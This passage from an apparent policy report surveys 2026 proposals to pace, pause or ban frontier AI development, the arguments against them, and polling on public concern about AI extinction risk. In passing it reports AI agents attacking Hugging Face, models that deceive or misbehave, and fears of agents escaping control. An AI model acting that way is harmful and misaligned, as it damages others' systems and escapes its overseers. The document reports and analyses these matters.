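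| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | US law with testing and a speed limit on AI that builds AI | Amodei | Mainly national, with coordination with China |

None of the appeals with many signatories explicitly calls for an international limit on AI development. The Red Lines call is international but doesn't specify a limit, while the superintelligence statement specifies one without explicitly making it international. These omissions are probably why each appeal could attract such different people. They also make signature counts a poor guide to how many signatories would accept the treaty MIRI drafted.

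### How the demands changed

The companies' demands have become stricter. Anthropic used to push mainly for transparency and backed bills in California, New York and Illinois. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reported that by June 2026 Amodei thought this was no longer enough and wanted mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In September he wanted the companies to slow down.

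In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained why he had changed his mind about timing but still thought the 2023 pause had made "little sense". He argued that the models of 2023 could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so researchers could make use of an extra year or two. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that people have to wait until models are dangerous enough to study before a pause can help them prepare.

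The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* described four levels of global coordination, Amodei's third step, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* noted that Amodei considered agreement on a full pause "unlikely".

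By November the speed limit had become a proposed American law. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it to help design the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work. That would allow about 26 generations a year, so it is hardly a limit yet, but it establishes the practice of waiting.

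Many campaigners and politicians have moved from calling for a six-month pause to calling for a ban with no end date. Greg Casar, the Democratic congressman who sponsors the ban with Sanders, replied to the November essay, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei had told CBS in September that a complete ban would mean never getting the medical breakthroughs, which he found unacceptable, as 龙 reported for a Chinese financial news site in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*.

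The two sides may be closer than this suggests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That is an objection to a unilateral pause. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted him to say whether he would favour a pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would, the dispute is about whether China would join. Otherwise, it is about whether developers can make superintelligence safe while developing it, which no treaty with China would settle.

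### The case against limits

Trump is the most powerful opponent of limits. He called the fear of AI a hoax, said in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering". In reply to the pacing campaign, Sacks pointed to product liability, the existing law that lets people sue over harmful products. Its advantage is that nobody needs to predict which models will be dangerous, but courts can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

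In practice, Trump's administration restricted frontier models in the summer of 2026 and released them selectively, with few published rules. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of one of its own. The White House has since endorsed outside evaluators in AI companies. So the administration accepts some control over finished models but opposes slowing the race to build better ones.

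The industry is divided too. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei on pacing, and Musk posted "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Mark Zuckerberg refused to join the call for a slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed "Pacing the Frontier". A company that is behind has a good commercial reason to refuse, because a slowdown could keep it behind. But Musk agreed with Amodei even though his company, xAI, was also behind, so this can't be the only explanation.

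The AI industry also spends money on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, started in 2025 with over $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, though OpenAI's chief executive now wants to pace frontier AI development. Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the opposing side. The committees have far larger budgets than groups like PauseAI, though perhaps not more money than the Future of Life Institute.

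#### Innovation

Opponents argue that people die because of every month of delay. Their best example comes from Amodei, whose father died of hepatitis C when treatment cured about 40% of patients. Within a few years, a new drug raised the cure rate to 95%. If AI brings such cures forward, slowing it means that some people die who would have lived, though nobody will be able to identify them.

The number depends on what the limits slow down. Amodei's waiting period would only delay better models, and researchers could keep using existing ones, including for medicine. A permanent ban on superintelligence could mean giving up far more, if a superintelligent system could have found cures that weaker ones can't. Supporters of a ban reply that people killed in an AI disaster wouldn't benefit from medicine. That reply is decisive only if the chance of disaster is high, so this argument mostly depends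 on how large the risk is.

#### China

Politicians in both parties make the argument about China. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), a response to Sanders's call to halt data centres, Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, warned that slowing innovation "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

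Amodei accepts much of this. He wants to slow American companies while holding China back with controls on chips, protection against model theft and a crackdown on distillation, in which developers train a model on a rival's output. The New Indian Express objected that this asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause by the leader can give the laggard a reason to speed up, until the laggard fears a catastrophe enough to stop too. Export controls don't create that fear, and they may create resentment. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony".

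Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thought the danger of a Chinese lead was "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model wouldn't obviously produce military domination, which also takes factories, energy and allies. If AI becomes so powerful that none of those matter, it isn't clear why the United States would still control it.

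Opponents of a treaty that would slow China too have to argue that China would cheat without being caught, and they have some grounds for this. The New Indian Express pointed out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other states couldn't detect them from a distance. SALT, the arms control talks that Amodei offers as a model, capped missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

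#### Concentration of power

Supporters and opponents of limits both say they fear concentrated power. Supporters worry that the winner of a race could dominate everyone else, while opponents worry about whoever enforces the limits. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control a kill switch for it, Freedom Bunker reported. The Blaze warned that an international regime could import other countries' restrictions on speech, which the US Constitution would forbid at home.

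The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general version of the argument in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They argue that keeping advanced AI in few hands would reduce competition and make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on the same few systems. This argument counts more against licences for a handful of companies than against a treaty that stops all of them, though such a treaty would need inspectors with considerable powers.

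#### Doubts about the risk

Some opponents think the danger is exaggerated. The Blaze recalled that OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears of fake news, impersonation and spam. The model looks primitive today and did no great harm. The episode is stronger evidence that AI companies can misjudge how soon a danger will arrive. It is weak evidence about whether agents that hack other companies' computers are dangerous, because the fears in 2019 were about people misusing a text generator.

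Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* identified the assumptions behind the letter "Pacing the Frontier", including that companies are close to fully automating AI research. Someone can doubt that assumption and still accept the rest of the letter. On ChinaTalk, the researcher Nathan Lambert raised the practical concern that nobody can measure the frontier well enough to pace it, but he still preferred pacing to a pause.

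### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

Critics on the left and right suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI warn about AI because they profit from doing so. One version of the charge is that saying a product could end the world makes it sound very powerful, which helps sell it. If this is right, the warnings should come mostly from people with something to sell, at times when companies need investors, and should do the companies little harm.

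The timing fits, since Amodei published the September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) remarked that Amodei was very concerned yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Quartz had already interpreted his January essay as partly a positioning statement.

But calling for a slowdown is an odd way to market an AI company. Each new capability helps to justify the next funding round, as Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* noted, so promising fewer of them might put investors off. The New Indian Express wrote in September that Anthropic's listing was expected to exceed $2 trillion. The company went public in November at about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Many things affect a valuation, so the shortfall doesn't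 show that the warnings cost Anthropic half a trillion dollars, but it doesn't suggest that they worked as marketing either.

Anthropic has also put itself at some disadvantage. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models, while Google had released four since mid-October. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A cynic can answer that Amodei announced the delay after the shares had gone on sale, and that outsiders can't easily check why a training date slipped. The marketing theory is less convincing for people who have nothing to sell, such as Hinton, who gave up a job at Google, and Jacob Coxon and the safety researcher Joe Benton, who left Anthropic.

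The other version of the charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Trump asked why business leaders would ask for regulation. On Stigler's account, they ask for the kind that hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. If AI companies are doing this, we would expect their proposals to be precise about measures that help incumbents and vague about measures that restrain them.

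OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 fits that prediction well. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal gave far more detail on how federal rules would override state laws than on tests, thresholds or assessing bodies. Amodei's September plan included an antitrust waiver so that companies could agree to limit the rate of progress, which is what a cartel would want. A waiting period would also benefit whoever is ahead when it starts. According to Hot Air, the outside evaluators Amodei favours have financial and personal ties to Anthropic, though his November plan would also let government agencies do the testing.

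Other parts of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain as self-interest. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed "in most areas", which leaves room for exceptions but is not what a company trying to avoid state regulation would ask for. He also wants companies that comply with the law to remain liable for the harm they cause. Critics often accuse safety-minded companies of wanting to ban open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, but the programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic says it has never advocated this. Musk endorsed the September essay even though his company had the most to lose from a frozen ranking.

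Even a sincere company may write rules that it finds easy to accept. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and concluded that the industry therefore can't police itself. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks, but Karpf replied that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks. Amodei now says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and the November plan would let the government block dangerous models. Thezvi doubted that mandatory risk reports would achieve much, because Anthropic had already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one for its own use.

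If the companies have captured the debate, that is a reason to have someone else draft the rules, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. It also explains little of the support for a ban, which would hurt the leading companies most. A cap on training below the size of existing models, as in MIRI's treaty, would hurt them badly too. But such a treaty could protect them from competition if it let them keep selling their existing models, because no newcomer could legally train a better one.

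## How worried people are and how much the issue matters to them

In April 2023, nearly half of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The share was almost the same three years later, although AI had become a much bigger topic in legislatures and company reports. Despite this concern, only 6% of US voters in a poll from early summer 2026 put AI among their two most important issues.

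### Did concern rise with attention?

Measuring trends in concern requires asking the same question repeatedly, which few pollsters have done. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, calls comparable opinion data on AI rare. One of the longest series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% in early August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, most recently in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 people with a margin of error of ±1.8 points.

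Most of the people who became mainly concerned in 2023 seem to have been equally excited and concerned before. The share who felt equally excited and concerned fell by ten points, while the share who were mainly excited fell by five. Concern was probably flat before ChatGPT, since Pew found 37% mainly concerned in November 2021, but Pew's question at the time described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, so that result isn't strictly comparable with the later one.

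Pew's question also doesn't distinguish between someone who is sick of customer service chatbots and someone who fears extinction. The polling firm YouGov asks directly how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter that called for a six-month pause, 19% of the 20,810 adults YouGov surveyed were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. In November, the figures in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) were similar, at 18% and 25%.

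Then concern fell. A YouGov survey from the end of 2024 had only 36% very or somewhat concerned, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, and by April 2026 the figure was back to 45%, according to YouGov (2026). The later samples had about 1,100 people each and margins of error of about four points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either the ten-point fall or the nine-point recovery. (YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so there may be other errors that the margin doesn't cover.)

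Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos have asked a broader question. In May 2023, 61% of Americans agreed that AI threatened humanity's future, 22% disagreed and 17% weren't sure, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*. Government Technology's *What Percentage of Americans Think AI Is Bad for Humanity* reported that in August 2025, 58% feared AI could put the future of humankind at risk and 20% disagreed. The later poll sampled 4,446 adults from a probability panel, with a margin of error of ±1.5 points, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). The two news reports word the statement differently, so the three-point difference isn't good evidence that opinion changed. The agree-or-disagree format probably inflated both figures by a similar amount.

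Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found the same dip and recovery as YouGov. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac University asks a similar question about people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

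| Question (US adults) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 38% (Dec) | 52% (Aug) | 51% (Aug) | 50% (June) | 52% (June) |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | – | 46% (Apr), 43% (Nov) | 36% (Nov–Dec) | 37% (Mar), 43% (June) | 45% (Apr) |
| Of these, very concerned | – | 19%, 18% | – | 16% (June) | 18% |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI puts humanity's future at risk | – | 61% (May) | – | 58% (Aug) | – |
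| Gallup: more harm than good | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | – | – | – | 44% (Apr) | 55% (Mar), 53% (Sept) |

The claim that attention raises concern fits 2023 well. Pew's figure had barely moved before then, and it jumped in the same months that ChatGPT dominated the news. These series can't show whether fear of extinction jumped too, because YouGov's series begins in April 2023, when the first surge was well under way.

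The claim fits the data after 2023 much less well. The share of company reports that mentioned AI risk more than quadrupled by 2025, while Pew's figure fell by two points. One possible explanation is that the people who were open to worrying about AI were already worried by the summer of 2023, and later news only confirmed what they believed. Much of the later attention was also promotional, which may be another reason.

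The 2024 dip in fear of extinction in YouGov's polling suggests some connection between attention and worry, since wars and climate pushed AI down the agenda that year. But that fear had begun to recover by June 2025, so neither the August lawsuit that brought a teenager's suicide wide coverage nor the October statement against superintelligence can have started the recovery. At the end of 2024, concern about extinction was also higher, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. That fits a connection too, though worried people may read up on AI more.

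The share of respondents who were very concerned about extinction has hardly changed, staying between 16% and 19% in every YouGov poll with a published breakdown. That share should have grown if three years of open letters and resignations had been turning mild unease into alarm. But the latest of these polls is from April 2026, before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July and Jacob Coxon gave his warning in September.

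### The Quinnipiac poll of September 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. The poll came out on September 30, three weeks after Coxon's post and one week after the Security Council met on AI safety. The university's pollsters ran it with Quinnipiac's business school and its school of computing and engineering, without a campaign group.

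Quinnipiac's figure is 28 points higher than the 45% YouGov found in April, but this does not by itself show that the events of the summer made people more worried, because the questions are quite different. YouGov asks about the possibility that AI *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac's release describes systems that "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be concerned about a potential threat. YouGov also recorded 18% as not sure, while at most about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer. Among people who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's. Wording could account for much of the remaining 20-point difference.

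A better test is the one question Quinnipiac asked both before and after the summer. In March, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, 53% did, while 34% expected more good than harm. The answers barely changed despite the alarming developments in between. But the question covers only daily life, and someone can think AI might destroy humanity and still find it useful for everyday tasks.

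In September, 38% were very concerned about survival. The same proportion were very concerned about AI in general in March, when Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 80% at least somewhat concerned. This may be a coincidence, but we would also expect this result if many respondents answer questions about AI from their overall feeling about it and don't form a separate view of each risk.

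Quinnipiac then asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen. Coxon and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues focus mainly on harm by autonomous agents, so campaigners and the public have different priorities. The 52% could still support a limit on development, since it would prevent misuse of any model it kept from being built. But misuse can also be addressed with milder measures, such as restricting who gets access and punishing those who abuse it, and fewer such measures are available against autonomous agents.

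Elsewhere in the poll, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% did not have much. Of those surveyed, 91% considered guardrails for AI very or somewhat important, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. People who trust the industry so little are unlikely to have got their concern from its chief executives, although they might take a warning more seriously from an employee who has just quit.

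### Catastrophe, jobs and data centres

Extinction ranks low among Americans' worries about AI. In April 2026, YouGov showed each respondent ten possible effects, drawn at random from a longer list, and asked about extinction separately. It found that 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 56% about political propaganda, 54% about the loss of privacy, 45% about the replacement of human jobs and 18% about the end of the human race.

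Concern about loss of control is harder to interpret. Fifty-seven percent were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, a share second only to that for deepfakes. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 67% thought AI would have unpredictable consequences that people could not control. Some of these people probably had escaping agents in mind, while others may have been thinking of automated decisions such as mortgage rejections. Still, far more people think humans could lose control of AI than are very worried that it will kill everyone.

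Opinion has clearly moved on jobs. Pew found that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026. But workers have not become more worried about their own work. Since July 2023, YouGov has asked them whether they are concerned about losing their job, hours or pay because of AI, and 34% to 36% have said yes nearly every time, including in April 2026.

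Greater concern about jobs is a poor predictor of support for a treaty. A worker who fears losing their job might want retraining, a tax on automation or a stronger union instead. An AI system far short of superintelligence could still replace them, and a limit on development might not help if the models that could do so already exist.

Data centres are a separate issue. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 4,531 adults for Reuters in June 2026 and found that 44% opposed building new data centres in the United States and 21% supported it. When Ipsos asked about one in the respondent's own community, opposition rose to 57%, with 40% strongly opposed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) put local opposition at 49%. The extra 13 points in the Ipsos poll come from people who oppose a data centre in their own community but don't oppose data centres in general.

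Concern about electricity bills probably explains much of the opposition to data centres. In the same Ipsos poll, 77% were concerned that AI could make electricity more expensive, and 75% that it could eliminate jobs in some professions. If enough towns refused data centres, this would slow AI development as surely as a treaty would, but only in places where residents get a say, and companies could build elsewhere. It would be a mistake to count these objectors as supporters of an international limit, since a developer that supplied its own power might win many of them over.

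### Outside the United States

Nearly all these figures are American, but an international limit needs at least one other country. Concern has risen faster in Australia. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64% of Australians think AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits, up from 52% two years earlier. Pew's figure rose by only one point over the same two years. Lowy's figure may be more sensitive because its question doesn't include Pew's "equally" option, so people have to choose between risks and benefits.

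People in China appear much more relaxed about AI than Americans. In a 2024 survey included in Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But the question was about products, and someone can like a translation app while fearing superintelligence. Online polls in China also tend to reach people who are more urban and better educated than the rest of the country. If the contrast does extend to catastrophic risk, a Chinese government that wanted a treaty couldn't cite public alarm as a reason for it. But it could sign one without public alarm, since it faces no election over the issue.

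### Urgent, compared with what?

Polls that ask only about AI make it look like a high priority. In May 2026, 40% of US voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together for Fox News. The sample is good, with 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file and a margin of error of ±3 points. But respondents didn't have to choose between AI and other issues, so they could call AI regulation extremely urgent and say the same about many other things.

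Voters also report high levels of concern about other issues. Another Fox News poll found that 86% were extremely or very concerned about inflation, 81% about health care and 80% about petrol prices. Concern about AI had grown but was "far from the top worry".

AI looks much less important when voters have to choose between issues. The online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% of all voters listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two.

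If 27% of voters think extinction from AI is likely, and 25% think so but don't rank AI among their top two issues, then only about 2% think extinction is likely and also rank AI in their top two. So only about 7% of those who think extinction is likely rank AI that highly, compared with 6% of voters in general. Because the figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.

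Young people are another group whose level of concern about AI does not match the priority they give it. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 57% of those aged 18 to 25 saw AI as highly risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also reports that young adults' concern has kept rising. In the Fox News poll of May, however, only 69% of voters under 30 thought regulation was urgent, compared with 84% of the oldest group. Older people may have more faith that regulation works, or be more likely to call any public problem urgent.

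### The midterm elections of November 2026

Americans elected a new Congress on November 3, eight weeks after Coxon's post. Polls before the election suggest AI decided few votes. When Ipsos asked people in June for the most important factor in their choice of candidate, 49% picked the cost of living, 22% democratic values and norms, 13% immigration and 5% crime. Ipsos didn't offer AI as an answer, which probably held its share down, but people who cared most about it could choose "something else". Only 9% chose that, including people with other unlisted concerns.

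The gap between concern and priority isn't limited to catastrophic risk. It also appears for electricity prices, through which AI might still have affected votes because data centres use so much power. In an Ipsos survey, 77% were concerned that AI would make electricity more expensive, but when asked which everyday expense Congress should deal with first, 4% chose electricity, compared with 26% for health care and 21% for housing.

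An issue can only move votes between parties if voters think the parties differ on it. In April, 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). The Annenberg centre surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March and asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. More people answered "about the same" for AI regulation (24%) than for any other area. The party gap was also smallest on AI regulation, where 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap is still very large, but it probably reflects party loyalty more than anything about AI, because most people know little about either politician's AI policy.

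Concern about AI differs little by party. Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans saw AI as highly risky for society. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on the Annenberg survey, thinks this leaves an opening for whichever party can convince people that it has the right approach. The similarity also helps explain why neither party had taken that opening by 2026, since Democrats and Republicans who wanted AI regulated had little reason to change sides over it.

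A rough calculation shows how much AI could have affected the vote. Suppose the 6% of voters who ranked it in their top two issues would otherwise have split evenly between the parties, and that AI made them split 60 to 40. The favoured party's lead would grow by 1.2 points. That could decide a close race, and a fight over a local data centre might have a larger effect in a particular district, but 1.2 points isn't a national swing that every politician would notice. The 60 to 40 split is also a generous assumption, because people don't always vote on the issues they call most important.

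All these polls were taken before the September surge, so AI may have mattered more by election day. Testing this would require either comparing the same voters' priorities in June and November or asking voters in an exit poll to choose from a list of issues that includes AI. Asking only whether AI had been "important" to their vote would have the same problem as the urgency question.

### Why worried people rank other issues first

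More people worry about AI than name it as a top issue, partly because respondents can worry about any number of issues but can name only two. If everyone were very worried about AI but slightly more worried about prices and health care, 100% would be concerned about AI and nobody would name it as a top issue. The Argument's headline that voters "don't care" is therefore too strong.

Much of the concern is also mild. Of the 45% who told YouGov in April that they were concerned about extinction from AI, three-fifths were only "somewhat" concerned. In the spring of 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction each worried more Americans than AI did.

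People tend to see AI as more of an issue for society than for themselves. When Eom and colleagues asked how risky AI would be, 49% saw high risk for society, 35% for the average American and 24% for themselves. YouGov found that 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. This view is coherent for harms such as deepfakes or unemployment, which may fall on other people, but not for extinction, which would kill everyone alive at the time. People who answer this way may expect extinction to come long after their own deaths, or may never have connected the two questions.

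Mild or distant concern can't fully explain The Argument's result, because even the 27% who think extinction is *likely* rank AI barely higher than anyone else does. Some may expect extinction centuries from now. Others may believe that nothing can stop it, which would make it reasonable to vote on other issues. Many may not believe it firmly enough to act on it, and may say "likely" to a pollster only to express dislike of AI. The differences matter to campaigners because a fatalist might respond to a credible treaty, while someone who was only expressing dislike might oppose one as soon as it became expensive.

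Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks that the danger of AI stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move very fast. Jain compares this to the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had long shown that ending Roe was unpopular but gave little indication of how badly it would hurt Republicans. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would have the same effect for AI.

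One weakness of the comparison is that overturning Roe took away something people already had, and voters knew which party to blame. After an AI disaster, they might blame a company, a foreign government or both political parties. Jain also cautions that "anyone who 'knows' the political implications is lying".

The events of 2026 partially test Jain's view. The attack on Hugging Face happened between June 3, when The Argument's poll closed, and October, but it harmed few voters. If about 6% still choose AI when asked the same question about top issues, then a real incident that serves as a warning isn't enough to make AI a higher priority for voters, and people may have to be hurt first. If the figure has doubled or tripled, Jain's threshold is lower than it looked in June.

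## Support for slowing, pausing or banning AI development

In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute survey, 82% of likely US voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. In the same survey, only 21% chose a ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Most Americans want AI companies to be more careful, but the number who want them to stop depends heavily on the other options in the question.

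### Is AI moving too fast?

The mildest question is whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. When Pew asked US adults in February 2026, 63% said too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% weren't sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Pew varies whether "too quickly" or "too slowly" comes first, so the order shouldn't favour either (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI Questionnaire*, 2026).

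The Associated Press and the research centre NORC got almost the same headline figure in October, after the September alarm. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported that 64% called the pace too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Those answers leave almost nobody undecided, however. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly and 65% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. The comparison is rough, because people who would have told Pew they weren't sure may have told AP-NORC that the pace was about right. But it gives no sign that the September alarm made more people want AI to slow down.

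A third poll found less support, even though its sponsor would probably have welcomed more. The sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a failed congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Half of the 1,502 registered voters polled in September said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a limit on it. They may want schools and employers to catch up, or they may trust the government even less than they trust AI companies.

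### Slow down, pause or stop

When pollsters offer several speeds for AI development, most people choose slowing down rather than stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported this in mid-September 2026, and Quinnipiac's poll later that month also found slowing down more popular than stopping.

People give less consistent answers when they are asked about each speed of development separately. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Of those surveyed, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Those figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% supported both slow development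 and an immediate pause.

On a separate question in that poll, about how developers should proceed with superhuman AI, 64% of adults again opposed going ahead under current conditions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that this 64% was made up of 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it once it was proven safe and controllable.

The research firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). The poll offered only two options: AI was already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or developers should continue because more powerful AI would bring significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom. Between 31% and 40% wanted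 developers to continue.

Digi24, a Romanian news site that retold Politico's article, described this as a majority for a pause. But 51% was the highest figure anywhere, and in the United States it was 48%, with 31% for continuing and 22% who didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The pause option also combined two ideas, so someone who doesn't fear AI but is happy with their current chatbot could choose it because AI is "good enough".

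In the Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. At least 15% of Americans therefore saw that much risk but did not choose a pause. Some of them may prefer regulation, which was not an option in the poll. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* interpreted another survey, covering nine European countries, as showing demand for rules rather than bans.

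The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, Common Dreams reported. The results came out the day after Jacob Coxon's warning, so most respondents had probably answered before it. The question combined the permanent ban with the temporary pause, so it is impossible to tell which of them respondents supported.

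A later Bryson Gillette poll found that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), published just before the midterms.

The table compares the main polls.

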